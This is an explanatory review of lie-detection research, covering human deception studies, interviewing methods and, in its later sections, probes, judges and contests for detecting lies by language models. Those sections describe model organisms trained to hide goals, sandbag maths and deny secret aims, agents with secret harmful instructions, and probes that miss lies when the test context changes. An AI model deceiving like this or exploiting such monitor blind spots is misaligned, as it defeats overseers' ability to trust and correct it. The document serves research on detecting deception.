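The choice of theory strongly affected how often the models judged people to be lying. Under the verifiability approach, which treats a lack of checkable details as a sign of lying, they called only 32.2% of statements true. Under Levine's own truth-default theory, they called 88.1% true. Accuracy varied much less, from 50.9% to 58.8%. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gives the models a rule for deciding when they have little evidence, but no new information about the statement. A rule can also mislead the models. On interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game, accuracy ranged from about 30% to 73% depending on the theory.

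More capable models can still be biased toward judging statements true. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025), a comparison of eight language models, found less of this truth bias in models that reason before answering than in other models, but still more than in people. Several advanced models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, did well on truths and poorly on lies.

Trained classifiers do better mainly because they are trained on many similar cases already labelled as lies or truths. From these, a classifier can learn which cues matter in this setting, in which direction and by how much, and where to set the threshold. An untrained model has only general ideas about how liars talk, which may not fit the people it is judging. Even a few labelled examples seem to help. Markowitz and Levine's *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) reports that language models were more accurate when the prompt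 included labelled lies and truths. But some of the trained classifiers' lead may come from giveaways in the data. If crowdworkers wrote the fake reviews in a collection, for example, only a model given the labels can learn to link crowdworkers' writing with fake reviews.

### The 94% result

The highest recent figure comes from *Lie detection and language models*, a blog post by Philosophy bear (2026) that analyzed transcripts from a Miami University database. Each of 80 people talked about someone they liked and someone they disliked. They described each person twice, once honestly and once pretending to feel the opposite way. People who watched the videos correctly guessed whether a statement was honest 51.8% of the time.

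Philosophy bear ran the transcripts through Ministral-3-8B, a small language model, and trained two logistic regressions on its activations, one for positive statements and one for negative statements. On statements held back from training, they classified 238 of 318 correctly, or 74.8%. A sample this small has a margin of error of about five points either way, so the result is consistent with the proposed ceiling.

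The higher figures come from easier tasks. In one, the classifier received two positive or two negative statements by the same speaker, one true and one false, and had to pick the lie. It was right in 139 of 159 pairs, or 87.4%. On the bell-curve assumption, a detector that is right about 74.8% of single statements would pick the lie in about 83% of random pairs, so the change of task explains most of the improvement. The rest may come from comparing each speaker's statements with each other, which removes differences in how people normally talk.

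The 94% figure comes from a third version, in which the classifier could also use the speaker's other two statements, labeled true or false. For example, to find the lie in a person's two negative statements, it could use the same person's two positive statements and their labels. The classifier also used the fact that exactly one of the negative statements was a lie. With this help, it picked correctly in 149 of 158 pairs, or 94.3%.

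The extra labels may reveal the answer. Each speaker described only two people, so the person in the honest positive statement is also the person in the dishonest negative one. Anyone who knows which positive statement is honest knows whom the speaker likes, and could then identify that person in the negative pair from a detail as small as "he" or "she", without detecting any sign of lying. Philosophy bear acknowledges a "real worry" that information about the answers may have leaked into the data, and treats the 94% figure as provisional.

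Even the more secure figures don't measure lie detection in general. Philosophy bear found that the pattern in the activations that separates honest from dishonest praise does not separate honest from dishonest criticism, and may even point slightly the other way. The regressions seem to detect whether the speaker likes the person, which is enough to expose someone who falsely claims to like a colleague. This could help an employer find out what staff think of a manager, which is troubling. It would be much less useful for checking an alibi, because the truth of an alibi doesn't depend on the speaker's feelings.

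Philosophy bear also asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, a far larger model that had not been trained for the task, to judge the same pairs of statements. It was right about 110 of 159 pairs, or 69.2%, compared with 87.4% for the regressions on the small model. By the same conversion as before, 69.2% on pairs is equivalent to about 64% on single statements. That is better than the average for the older models in the 39,200-judgment study, though it comes from only one dataset. The transcripts evidently contained information that the larger model did not use when simply asked for a verdict.

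### Faces and voices

Video should help if lies leave traces in the face or voice that people overlook. *SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to build detectors that work on new kinds of recordings. The organizers supplied measurements of facial movement, gaze, emotion and sound from four datasets: courtroom clips, two sets of laboratory recordings and segments of an American talk show. In the first stage, they tested the entries on clips from a British comedy game show. Eighteen teams took part.

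In the second stage, the winning team reached 71.35% accuracy. Its software turned measurements of features such as blinking and lip movement into written descriptions, which a language model then analyzed. The next two teams scored 57.6% and 57.2%, but these figures overstate how well their detectors worked. Zhu and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine precision and the true positive rate into one number out of 100. The second team's was 7.69 and the third's 11.31. Given these scores, the second team's detector was at most 1.8 points more accurate than a program that gave every clip the same verdict, and the third team's at most 2.7 points. The winner's result shows that good performance on unfamiliar recordings is possible, but one success among 18 entries needs repeating.

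Part of the difficulty is a shortage of good recordings. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *DecepGPT* that small datasets lead models to learn shortcuts, which are features that happen to accompany lying in one dataset but not in others. The courtroom dataset has only 121 clips of 56 speakers. It also includes the widely reported trial of Jodi Arias, which a language model might recognize from news reports in its training data. This could have contributed to the nearly 80% accuracy on trial testimony that *Hidden in Plain Sight* reports for models not trained to detect lies.

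Accuracy figures can also be misleading when a dataset contains many more lies than truths. In the talk-show set, 862 of 1,049 statements are lies, so calling every statement a lie is right 82% of the time. Huang and colleagues have assembled a larger collection, with 1,695 clips from four countries' versions of the television show *To Tell the Truth*. Two contestants lie about their identity for every one who tells the truth, so calling every contestant a liar is right 67% of the time.

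So far, video has not clearly outperformed text. This fits Hartwig and Bond's finding that the mixture of visible, vocal and verbal cues made no difference, although they did not study machine learning. Better recordings could still change this.

### What to expect from a new detector

On this view, a text classifier trained on plenty of verified lies and truths from the right setting should be correct about 70–75% of the time when half the statements are lies, and perhaps nearer 60% for statements from face-to-face interviews. A general chatbot without such training should do only a little better than chance. More data about the same speaker may help a good deal, if the developer can keep the correct labels from leaking into it.

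An accuracy of 74.4% is useful for some purposes. If one statement in ten were a lie, and the classifier were equally accurate on lies and truths, about 24% of the statements it flagged would be lies, compared with 12% of those flagged by people. An insurer with thousands of claims could use it to choose which ones to check first. But about three of every four people it flagged would be honest, so a flag could not justify an accusation. Having a human make the final decision may not solve this. Loconte and colleagues cite experiments in which human involvement made an otherwise accurate detector worse.

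There is much less evidence on hostile intent. Only 3 of the 289 reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed dealt mainly with future intentions or promises. They also excluded studies of deception by language models, so their 74% figure does not estimate how well a classifier would catch an AI system lying.

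## The view that lies are caught by evidence and questioning

In most deception experiments, the judge gets a stranger's statement and nothing to compare it with. Timothy Levine and many researchers on police interviewing think this is a large part of why people do so badly at detecting lies. They argue that outside the laboratory, people catch liars with facts, confessions and well-chosen questions, and seldom by watching or listening for signs of lying.

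### Truth-default theory

*How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life* (Sánchez, Masip and Herrero, 2021) summarizes Levine's truth-default theory, which starts from the claim that most people are honest most of the time. They lie when the truth would stop them getting something they want, and a few prolific liars tell most lies. People therefore believe what they hear without considering whether it is a lie, and they are usually right. They become suspicious only if something prompts them, such as an obvious motive, a contradiction, a warning from someone else or a shifty manner. But manner is a poor guide to who is lying, so accurate detection usually comes later, through evidence or a confession.

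Laboratory experiments hide this default because researchers ask participants to look for lies. According to *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, people who haven't been asked to do so catch almost no lies as they hear them.

The theory also offers an explanation for the familiar 54% accuracy. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine attributes it to a few "transparent" liars who give themselves away, while everyone else's manner is unrelated to their honesty. Bond and DePaulo's judges doubted 38.7% of truths and 47.6% of lies. That gap would appear if about one liar in seven were transparent and the rest were doubted as often as honest people. But it would also appear if every liar showed faint signs of lying, so we can't tell from these averages which explanation is right.

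Other evidence comes from asking people how they caught a lie in the past. Sánchez and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of four such studies, in which 82% of the indicators people mentioned were information such as physical evidence, other people's reports and confessions, and 17% were behaviour. However, *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?* (Sánchez and Masip, 2020) found the reverse among 70 students. Those who described one specific lie mentioned an average of 3.1 behavioural signs and 1.8 pieces of outside information.

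Behaviour might still matter before people have evidence. Novotny, Carr and colleagues argue in *How People Really Suspect and Discover Lies* that nonverbal clues make people suspicious, which leads them to look for hard evidence, though *How People Really Suspect Lies* (2019) disputes their analysis. None of these studies can measure how accurately people detect lies, because participants can't report lies they never discovered and may remember some honest statements as lies.

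### What a few facts add

Experiments show that background knowledge helps people judge much more accurately whether someone is lying. Sánchez and colleagues describe eight experiments in which judges who had only the speaker's behaviour to go on were right 57% of the time, while those who also had relevant background information were right 75% of the time.

In another experiment they describe, judges who only watched the speakers were 51% accurate, those who learned only what incentive each speaker had to lie or tell the truth were 97% accurate, and those who had both kinds of information were 76% accurate. The 97% was possible only because the incentives almost determined who lied. Those judges were predicting lies from motives and could have done so before anyone spoke. Judges who knew the incentives did worse when they also saw the speakers, presumably because some of them trusted what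 they saw over the incentives, which were a much better guide.

In *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, Levine (2022) distinguishes counting the details in a statement from considering what they mean. The number of details is a cue, like pitch or pauses, and it can mislead. Levine, for example, has no visual memory and could not honestly give a visually detailed account of something he had witnessed. Interviewers can judge whether a particular detail fits the facts only if they know the facts, so Levine advises them to investigate before they interview.

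### Questions that expose a lie

Questions help detect lies only if they lead liars and honest people to answer differently. Levine reports that simply seeing someone questioned makes observers more likely to believe that person, but no more accurate.

The strategic use of evidence does this by having the interviewer withhold what they know at first. Suppose a camera recorded a man entering a storeroom from which a laptop later disappeared. If the interviewer shows him the footage first, he can say he went in for printer paper, whether or not he is the thief. If the interviewer first asks him to describe his afternoon and then asks about the storeroom, an innocent man has little reason to hide the visit. A thief may deny it, and the footage then contradicts him. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015), a summary of Levine's work, reports 85% accuracy for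 this strategy, compared with about 55% for people who only observe.

Two Gothenburg psychologists, Timothy Luke and Pär-Anders Granhag, propose revealing the evidence to a suspect one piece at a time. Science Focus' *How to actually catch a liar* explains that the interviewer watches whether the suspect keeps changing the story to fit. But honest people also misremember, especially after a long time, and may correct themselves when reminded. The method also needs sound evidence that the suspect doesn't know about. Even then, footage of a man in a storeroom might prove only that he was there, since he may have lied about it for some reason other than theft.

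When interviewers have no evidence yet, they can use the verifiability approach, which means asking for details that someone could check, such as a phone call, a card payment or the name of a companion. Liars want to sound convincing, but a checkable detail could expose them, so the approach predicts that they will offer fewer than truth-tellers do. The average difference that Loconte and colleagues used gives an accuracy of only about 60%. The difference may be larger for alibis. Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024), in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, cite an estimate of 0.94 standard deviations, which would allow about 68% accuracy on an even split of lies and truths. Levine advises checking the details, which researchers usually only count.

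Another technique makes the interview more mentally demanding, for example by asking for events in reverse order. The theory is that lying takes more effort than telling the truth, so the added demand should make liars stumble or give less detailed accounts. Loconte and colleagues cite 71% accuracy for this technique, against 56% for standard interviews, but the higher figure may be partly due to small samples. Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, considers the technique another attempt to detect lies from cues. He accuses its supporters of using meta-analyses to dismiss rival theories while relying on their own studies to defend their theory.

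Interviewing researchers do not all agree on why questions help catch lies. If questions make liars behave differently, a machine could learn to recognise the difference, but it would need access to the facts if questions work by producing claims that someone can check.

### Judging by detail alone

The detail heuristic is the simplest of these methods and needs no interview. Lob and colleagues asked people to rate how detailed a statement was from 0 to 10, and to call it true if they gave it 6 or more and a lie otherwise. The statements came from students who all said they had been looking for a place to study, but some of them had instead stolen a copy of an exam.

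In the first experiment, with 109 participants, people using the rule were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 52.6% for people who judged however they liked. In the second, with 88 participants, the figures were 71.8% and 56.9%. The second experiment used two sets of videos. In one, liars and truth-tellers looked away about equally often, and the rule raised accuracy from 57.1% to 83.5%. In the other, the truth-tellers looked away far more than the liars, and the rule made almost no difference (59.5% with it, 56.8% without).

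Lob and colleagues attribute the drop to misleading eye contact, which apparently influenced people even though they had been told to judge only the detail. But the original interviewers had rated the truthful statements 4 points more detailed than the lies in the first set and only 2 points more detailed in the second, so part of the drop may reflect a weaker cue. A third experiment, with 144 participants, again found that the rule helped overall but did not fully protect people from misleading eye contact.

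The 83.5% accuracy is unlikely to hold for ordinary statements. Given the typical difference in detail that Vrij and colleagues cite, even a perfectly consistent judge would be right only about 61% of the time. Zickfeld and Elbæk also failed to reproduce one of the two earlier results they rechecked, which is another reason for caution.

Detail is also better at supporting a true account than at exposing a false one. *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* points out that most verbal cues are things truth-tellers do more often. If an interviewer finds few of them, the person could be lying, have a poor memory or have had little to describe. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, tested 246 people on their knowledge of verbal cues. Those who knew more found true statements slightly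 more credible (a correlation of 0.14) but were no more doubtful of false ones (0.01).

### The expert questioners

The highest accuracy comes from two experiments by Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014), in *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information*. According to Jarrett (2014), in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*, students took a difficult quiz for cash prizes, each with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. The experimenter then left the room, giving them a chance to look at the answers.

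In the first experiment, a professional interrogator questioned 33 students for about four minutes each. He asked how they had got their answers right, how someone might have cheated and what their partner would say when questioned. He also threatened an investigation if they had cheated to sabotage the study, but suggested that cheating for money wouldn't be so bad. He judged all 33 correctly. However, only four had cheated, so judging everyone honest would have been 88% accurate. All four cheaters also confessed.

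In the second, stronger experiment, five US federal agents conducted 89 interviews, 40 of which involved cheating. The agents were right about whether cheating had taken place in 97.8% of interviews, and about who had cheated in 95.5%. When 34 other students watched a sample of the recordings, they were 93.6% accurate, which suggests that the agents' skill lay more in getting revealing answers than in interpreting them.

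The obvious objection is that a confession leaves nothing to detect, and the agents obtained confessions in 34 of the 40 cases of cheating. An accuracy of 97.8% means two mistakes in 89 interviews, presumably both among the 55 without a confession. Six of those 55 involved cheating, so the agents must have recognised at least four of the six without a confession. But six cases are far too few to show how well they would do against people who keep denying it.

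Levine would reply that in real life people often catch liars by getting a confession, and that the usual experiments are unrealistic because they rule this out. That is a fair defence of questioning, but the result still doesn't measure how well anyone can tell from a person's behaviour that they are lying. The students also had little to lose by confessing, while someone facing prison has much more reason not to confess.

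Pressure to confess can also produce false confessions. None occurred in the 78 interviews in which nobody had cheated, but a sample of that size is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. The psychologist Amina Memon warns in the Science Focus article that police who pressure suspects because of a hunch can draw false confessions. A review by the US government's High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group (HIG) concluded that non-coercive methods that build rapport and gather information are the most effective.

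Levine (2018) describes a field trial in which Ormerod and Dando gave airport security agents two weeks of training, either in spotting suspicious behaviour or in actively questioning passengers about what they said. The agents who looked for suspicious behaviour caught 3% of the mock passengers sent to test them, while those who asked questions caught about two-thirds. These are true positive rates, so they don't show how many honest travellers each method would delay.

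### How far to trust the techniques

Many of these results come from the people who developed the methods. Levine's group ran the expert questioning experiments, and Bruno Verschuere, who helped develop the detail heuristic, worked on Lob and colleagues' study. The results may still be right, and Lob and colleagues registered their hypotheses before collecting data, but tests by independent teams with new speakers would provide better evidence.

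The techniques also work only if the person being questioned talks. A suspect who stays silent, or says "I don't remember", gives the interviewer little to check. Levine and colleagues themselves say high accuracy requires a situation in which what people say is informative and asking them to be honest might work.

The benefit of comparing a statement with the facts is better supported. It appears in several sets of experiments and doesn't depend on liars behaving in any particular way. This comparison is also the part of lie detection that a computer can most easily take over.

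### What a machine could check

Insurance software can compare the date of a reported theft with the date the owner sold the item. A monitor can compare an AI agent's claim that it sent an email with the log of what it sent. Neither check depends on how liars look or write, so a calm or practised liar gains no advantage. On this view, machines with good records should do much better than the 70–75% typical of text classifiers, but only on claims the records cover. Giving a language model a theory of deception, as Markowitz and Levine did, doesn't supply the facts needed to check a claim.

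Such a system detects contradictions, which is easier than detecting lies. Like the machine with the perfect encyclopaedia, it would flag honest mistakes and miss true statements meant to mislead. An automated interviewer could get closer to intent by asking for an account before revealing the record. If the person denies something they could hardly have forgotten, an honest mistake becomes less likely, though the denial still would not show why they lied.

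Success at checking records is therefore no evidence that a machine can read intent from a face, a voice or a style of writing. If a system does both, the records may account for all of its accuracy. The company selling it would have to test how well it reads intent on cases where no record reveals the answer, just as the expert questioners' skill at reading people can be measured only in the interviews without a confession.

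Hostile intent is even harder to check, because no record of the harmful act exists yet. A border system may be able to confirm that a traveller has registered for a conference, but not what they plan to do there. It might find a false cover story or signs of preparation, which investigators could follow up.

AI agents are easier to check than people in one respect, because software can log every file they open and every command they run. But these logs don't show what an agent believed.

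## The view that AI systems are easier to read than people

Some AI researchers expect lie detection to work better on machines than it ever has on people, even if machines lie just as well. They expect this because a developer can save every activation behind every word a language model produces, while nobody can record everything that happens in a suspect's brain during an interview.

### The case for AI targets

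The Deception Team at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argues for this view in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026). If a model is being deceptive, the team writes, "this fact is represented somewhere in its internal computations". A model could learn to deny by reflex that it is misaligned. But to lie only when it will not be caught, and to keep its lies consistent, it probably has to track both the truth and the fact that it is hiding it. A detector with access to the model's internals could look for signs of this tracking.

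The team also argues that even a cleverer reader can't overcome some limits of reading a model's output. They trained one model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question, and to deny having this goal. Nothing in the denial shows that it is false. They trained another model to judge whether answers were dangerous. It was accurate on nearly everything, but always rated its own answers about bioweapons as safe. A linear probe could not collude in this way, because it "has no preferences or goals that an adversarial model could appeal to".

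Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times without it remembering, whereas a human suspect would notice the repetition. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), another FAR.AI study, asked models multiple-choice questions ten times each and kept the questions that got the same answer every time. It then added a hint pointing to a different answer and ran each question up to 16 more times, to collect honest and dishonest answers to the same question.

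Test cases are also easier to produce for AI systems than for people. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their detectors on 152,980 transcripts, nearly six times the number of messages in all the human studies that Hartwig and Bond pooled in 2014. Researchers can also train a model organism to keep a particular secret, so they know what it is hiding. But Cooney and colleagues point out that nobody has examples of the case that worries researchers most, highly capable misaligned models that deceive strategically.

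### Transcripts alone

These advantages mostly disappear if the detector has only a transcript. In the party game Mafia, a few players secretly belong to the mafia and try to avoid being voted out by the rest. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play all ten parts in 35 games, with two mafia members in each, and took another 28 games, played by people online, from an existing collection. They removed anything that revealed the players' roles, then asked GPT-4 Turbo to name the two mafia members.

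It named at least one correctly in 52.3% of the AI transcripts and 58.6% of the human ones. Random guessing would have scored 37.8% and 40.3%. It named both correctly in 8.1% of the AI transcripts and 12.6% of the human ones.

Kao and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that language models deceive better than people. Their 198 transcripts come from only 63 games, because they tested each game several times, cutting the transcript off after one day of play, then two, and so on. Even if all 198 were independent, the gap of 6 percentage points would be smaller than its standard error of about 7 points. On the fourth day the gap reversed, though only 17 games lasted that long.

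The games also differed in ways unrelated to lying. AI players wrote about 29,500 words per game and people about 430. The detector based some guesses on how the other players had voted, so its lower score might mean that the AI townspeople were worse at finding the mafia. Both models are also old by late-2026 standards. Still, the study gives no reason to think that AI deceivers are easier to spot from their words.

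Lies about general knowledge are easier to detect from a transcript. The AI research group EleutherAI chose 60 trivia questions that Google's Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it had got wrong every time. The group paired every question with the same reply, that the model didn't know the answer, so the reply was false for half the questions. Three other language models judged whether each reply was false, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76, even though only the questions differed.

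The judges seem to have used their own knowledge to estimate what Gemma knew. One judge's success or failure at answering a question predicted whether Gemma's denial was false, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Language models learn from much the same text, so what one knows is a fair indication of what another knows. This overlap helps a model judge other models, but not when the lie is about something private, such as a hidden goal.

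### Asking the model

Another approach is to ask the suspect model whether it lied. Taken at face value, the answer is weak evidence, because a model that lied once can lie again and an honest model can give the wrong answer. When Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, a widely used Meta model, about hidden goals and similar faults, its answers to 17–27% of the questions reported faults that nobody had trained into it.

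Their "Did you lie?" method uses the model's activations as it answers, rather than the answer itself. To train it, they told a model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then stick to the lie. They asked which country a famous city is in, keeping only questions the model could answer correctly under neutral instructions. Then they asked whether it had lied in its last message, and trained a probe on the activations at the word "yes" or "no". Because the model was told to confess to some lies and deny others, the probe can't rely on that word alone to separate lies from honest answers.

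In a June 2026 study, Cooney and colleagues compared this method with three others on 31 models, with 2 billion to about 1 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models lied because they had been prompted to. All four methods worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to monitor stronger systems.

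The researchers then trained 13 model organisms from two of Alibaba's Qwen models, each with one of seven secrets. One organism treats the user as a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that it should use the feminine form "allée". When asked directly whether the user is male or female, it reasons that it knows, and then denies knowing. The researchers kept only lies for which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also checked that some of the secrets affected tasks outside the training data. For instance, the organisms that sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, in mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions.

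The table gives median results for prompted lies and for the lies the organisms had been trained to tell. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on lies and on truths.

| Method | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the original answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
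| Pattern of answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The trained lies were much harder to detect, though the two probes still ranked a lie above a truth about three times out of four. So much of the fall to 0.52 for the probe on the original answer probably comes from its threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary requests and which no longer suited these models. Training also seems to weaken the signal itself. When the researchers prompted an ordinary Qwen model to keep the user's gender secret, the "Did you lie?" probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85.

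The fourth method was a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the whole transcript, including the written reasoning. It scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the researchers had made this test easier by keeping only lies that the reasoning revealed. On four older models that don't write out their reasoning, it scored between 0.52 and 0.60.

Cooney and colleagues judge these results against a "weak hope" and a "strong hope". The weak hope is that lie detectors can be one of several tools for auditing a model, even if they respond to something that merely accompanies lying. The strong hope is that they can support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a 95% probability that it does not have a particular goal. The researchers consider the weak hope plausible and the strong hope far out of reach.

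### How a linear probe works

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.

The standard recipe comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, who published it in 2025. As Cooney and colleagues describe it, it has five steps:

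1. Take simple factual statements and enter each one as the model's answer, after an instruction either to be honest or to deceive.
2. Cut off the last five words of each statement, and save one layer's activations for the last five tokens that remain.
3. Use logistic regression to find weights that separate the two kinds of instruction.
4. To score a new answer, apply the weights to every token in it and average the results.
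5. Set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of the model's answers to ordinary requests.

If *h*<sub>*t*</sub> is the list of activations at token *t*, *w* the list of weights and *T* the number of tokens in the answer, then

score = (1/*T*) × (*w* · *h*<sub>1</sub> + *w* · *h*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w* · *h*<sub>*T*</sub>)

where *w* · *h* means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the products. Researchers often call *w* a direction, because the score measures how far the activations point that way. A simpler way to find a direction is to subtract the average activations for honest answers from the average for deceptive ones.

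*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that Apollo's probes had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on strategic deception that they had not been trained on. This was impressive for probes trained on plain statements of fact, although the share of lies they caught at a strict threshold later proved lower than Apollo had reported.

Small choices in how a probe is trained can greatly affect its performance. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the instructions used in training explained 70.6% of the variation, much more than the choice of layer or training statements.

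### What internal access adds

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much internal access helps. They trained detectors for four open models, first on the text of the replies, then with word probabilities added, and then with hidden layers added one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. The first hidden layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A detector given one hidden layer scored 0.92 with 100 training transcripts, while one given no hidden layers scored only 0.90 with 3,000.

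With full access and the most data, the average was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training, though only 0.67 on other kinds. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma.

This comparison probably overstates the advantage of internal access. Goyal and colleagues' text detector used token counts and had no factual knowledge. A language model reading the same replies could have identified some of them as false.

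A contest in July 2026 gave text-based lie detection a better chance. In Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), 19 teams built lie detectors for models from three families. In one track, a detector could read the conversation, question the suspect model and use a small language model as a judge. In the other, it could also use the suspect model's internals.

EleutherAI led for most of the month. In its text method, the judge first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply, then listed the factual claims in that reply and decided whether it was honest or deceptive. This method averaged an AUROC of 0.926 on the two datasets behind the public leaderboard, and adding internal signals raised the average only to 0.945. A rival team, SAIN Groningen, overtook EleutherAI on the last day with scores of about 0.95 and 0.97. Three basic probes that EleutherAI lists as baselines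 averaged between 0.57 and 0.64, below the 0.76 of a basic language model judge.

The final ranking used ten hidden datasets. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) could test their detectors on eight of them. On those eight, the best entry with internal access averaged 0.868. The winner of the internal-access track had the suspect model judge its own transcript. A linear probe trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions averaged 0.784, which would have put it fifth of 30 entries. Every entry did badly on transcripts of Blood on the Clocktower, a hidden-role game much like Mafia, where the best score was 0.61 even with internal access.

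The strongest results for probes come from Hollinsworth and colleagues' October 2026 study. Their training transcripts mostly contain falsehoods that contradict something earlier in the same conversation, so the labels don't depend on any one model's beliefs. Their larger probes combine activations from six layers and many tokens. They also use a follow-up question, such as "Did you respond truthfully?". The researchers supply the answer "yes", then "no", and compare the probe's scores for the two.

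In one test, AI agents worked on ordinary tasks, and some also had secret instructions to do something harmful. The best probe picked out the harmful steps with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read only the agents' actions. The difference was larger at a strict threshold. When each detector flagged 1% of honest steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than the language model Kimi K3 did. The researchers set these thresholds on the test data, so both detectors might do worse in practice.

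The probe seems to have detected more than the secret instructions, which Kimi K3 had no access to. The honest steps included those that the same agents took before they began the harmful task, and a probe that responded only to the instructions would have flagged those steps too.

Another test used two model organisms that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one was lying, and the transcripts did not show which. A probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' study, the median AUROC was about 0.91. That study's own probe had scored 0.75, though the two studies did not use exactly the same test cases.

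A simpler method did just as well on these organisms. The researchers asked each one whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no". The median AUROC was again about 0.91. So asking a model can work well if the investigator can see these probabilities. In the tests with harmful agents, however, the best probes detected more at strict thresholds than this method did.

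### Probes and polygraphs

Probes and polygraphs both measure something that tends to accompany lying but may also occur without it, as fear does in an innocent suspect. Al Zami and colleagues cite studies in which probes responded to negation, improbable text, conversations about deception or writing style. Anyone who uses either instrument therefore needs an argument that its signal is specific to lying.

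Their own experiments show how a probe can go wrong. They built one by comparing a model's activations when it played characters who hide what they know with its activations when it played honest ones. Then they tested it on replies to hazardous questions, where models sometimes falsely deny knowing the answer. The probe flagged 88% of the false denials, but also 95% of the true ones and none of the honest replies that claimed knowledge, so it was detecting denials whether or not they were lies.

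Probe researchers can test for this far more strictly than polygraph examiners can. They can have a model give the same denial truthfully and falsely with little else changed, which no examiner can do with a suspect. Al Zami and colleagues repeated the comparison using only replies that read "I do not know the answer." Three detectors built from role-play then scored between 0.71 and 0.72, within the range that randomly chosen weights could reach. Another detector scored 0.79. The researchers had built it by entering the same denial after questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, so that the detector could not rely on differences in wording.

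Sweating does not help a person lie, but a model computes its answers from its activations, so researchers can change the activations and see how the answers change. Al Zami and colleagues did this while a Llama model answered questions about a fact it had reason to hide. Pushing the activations along one of the role-play directions cut the average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pushing them along two random directions had no such effect. This suggests that the role-play direction plays some part in concealment, though the model also took on the manner of the deceptive characters, and a single AI reader scored all the answers.

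The polygraph has one advantage over probes, which is that an examiner can use the same instrument on everyone because human bodies are broadly alike. Cooney and colleagues had to train separate probes for every model. Even the method for building a detector may not carry over from one model to another. On models from Meta, Mistral and Google, one of Al Zami and colleagues' role-play detectors transferred between kinds of lie better than ordinary probes did, but on a model from Alibaba it transferred worse than they did.

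Neither instrument can detect a purpose that isn't active during the test. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. When the prompt said the user was a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials while flagging 2% of honest answers. When the prompt said the user was on the free plan, the probe flagged just 2% of the same denials, so an auditor who tested the model as a free user would have missed almost all of them. The model behaved normally with free users, and the researchers suggest that it may not have "believed" it had the goal when dealing with them.

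## Whether anyone knows which statements were lies

A detector's measured accuracy depends on how reliably the people testing it know which statements were lies. Experimenters know this when they tell people to lie, but police officers usually don't, and neither do AI developers who suspect that a model is hiding something. Polygraph researchers have argued for decades about how to find out who was lying, and developers of newer detectors face the same difficulty.

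### How polygraph tests work

As far as anyone knows, no bodily response occurs only when people lie. Polygraph examiners therefore compare one person's responses to different questions. They don't compare people with each other, because some people react strongly to everything.

The most common method is the comparison question test. As the National Research Council describes it, the examiner takes these steps:

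1. Write relevant questions about the matter under investigation, such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?"
2. Write comparison questions that almost anyone would answer with a lie, such as whether the person ever stole from someone who trusted them before the age of 18. In some versions, the examiner tells the person to lie in answer to these.
3. Go over the questions with the person in advance.
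4. Ask the questions while the polygraph records the person's responses.
5. Compare the responses. If the relevant questions produced stronger ones, the verdict is deceptive. If the comparison questions did, it is truthful. If there is little difference, it is inconclusive.

In theory, a guilty person lies when answering both the relevant and the comparison questions but worries more about the relevant ones. An innocent person lies only when answering the comparison questions, and so should react to them at least as strongly as to the relevant ones. But relevant questions can be more threatening even to innocent people. A weapons scientist who has never spied may react more strongly to "Have you committed espionage?" than to a question about petty theft.

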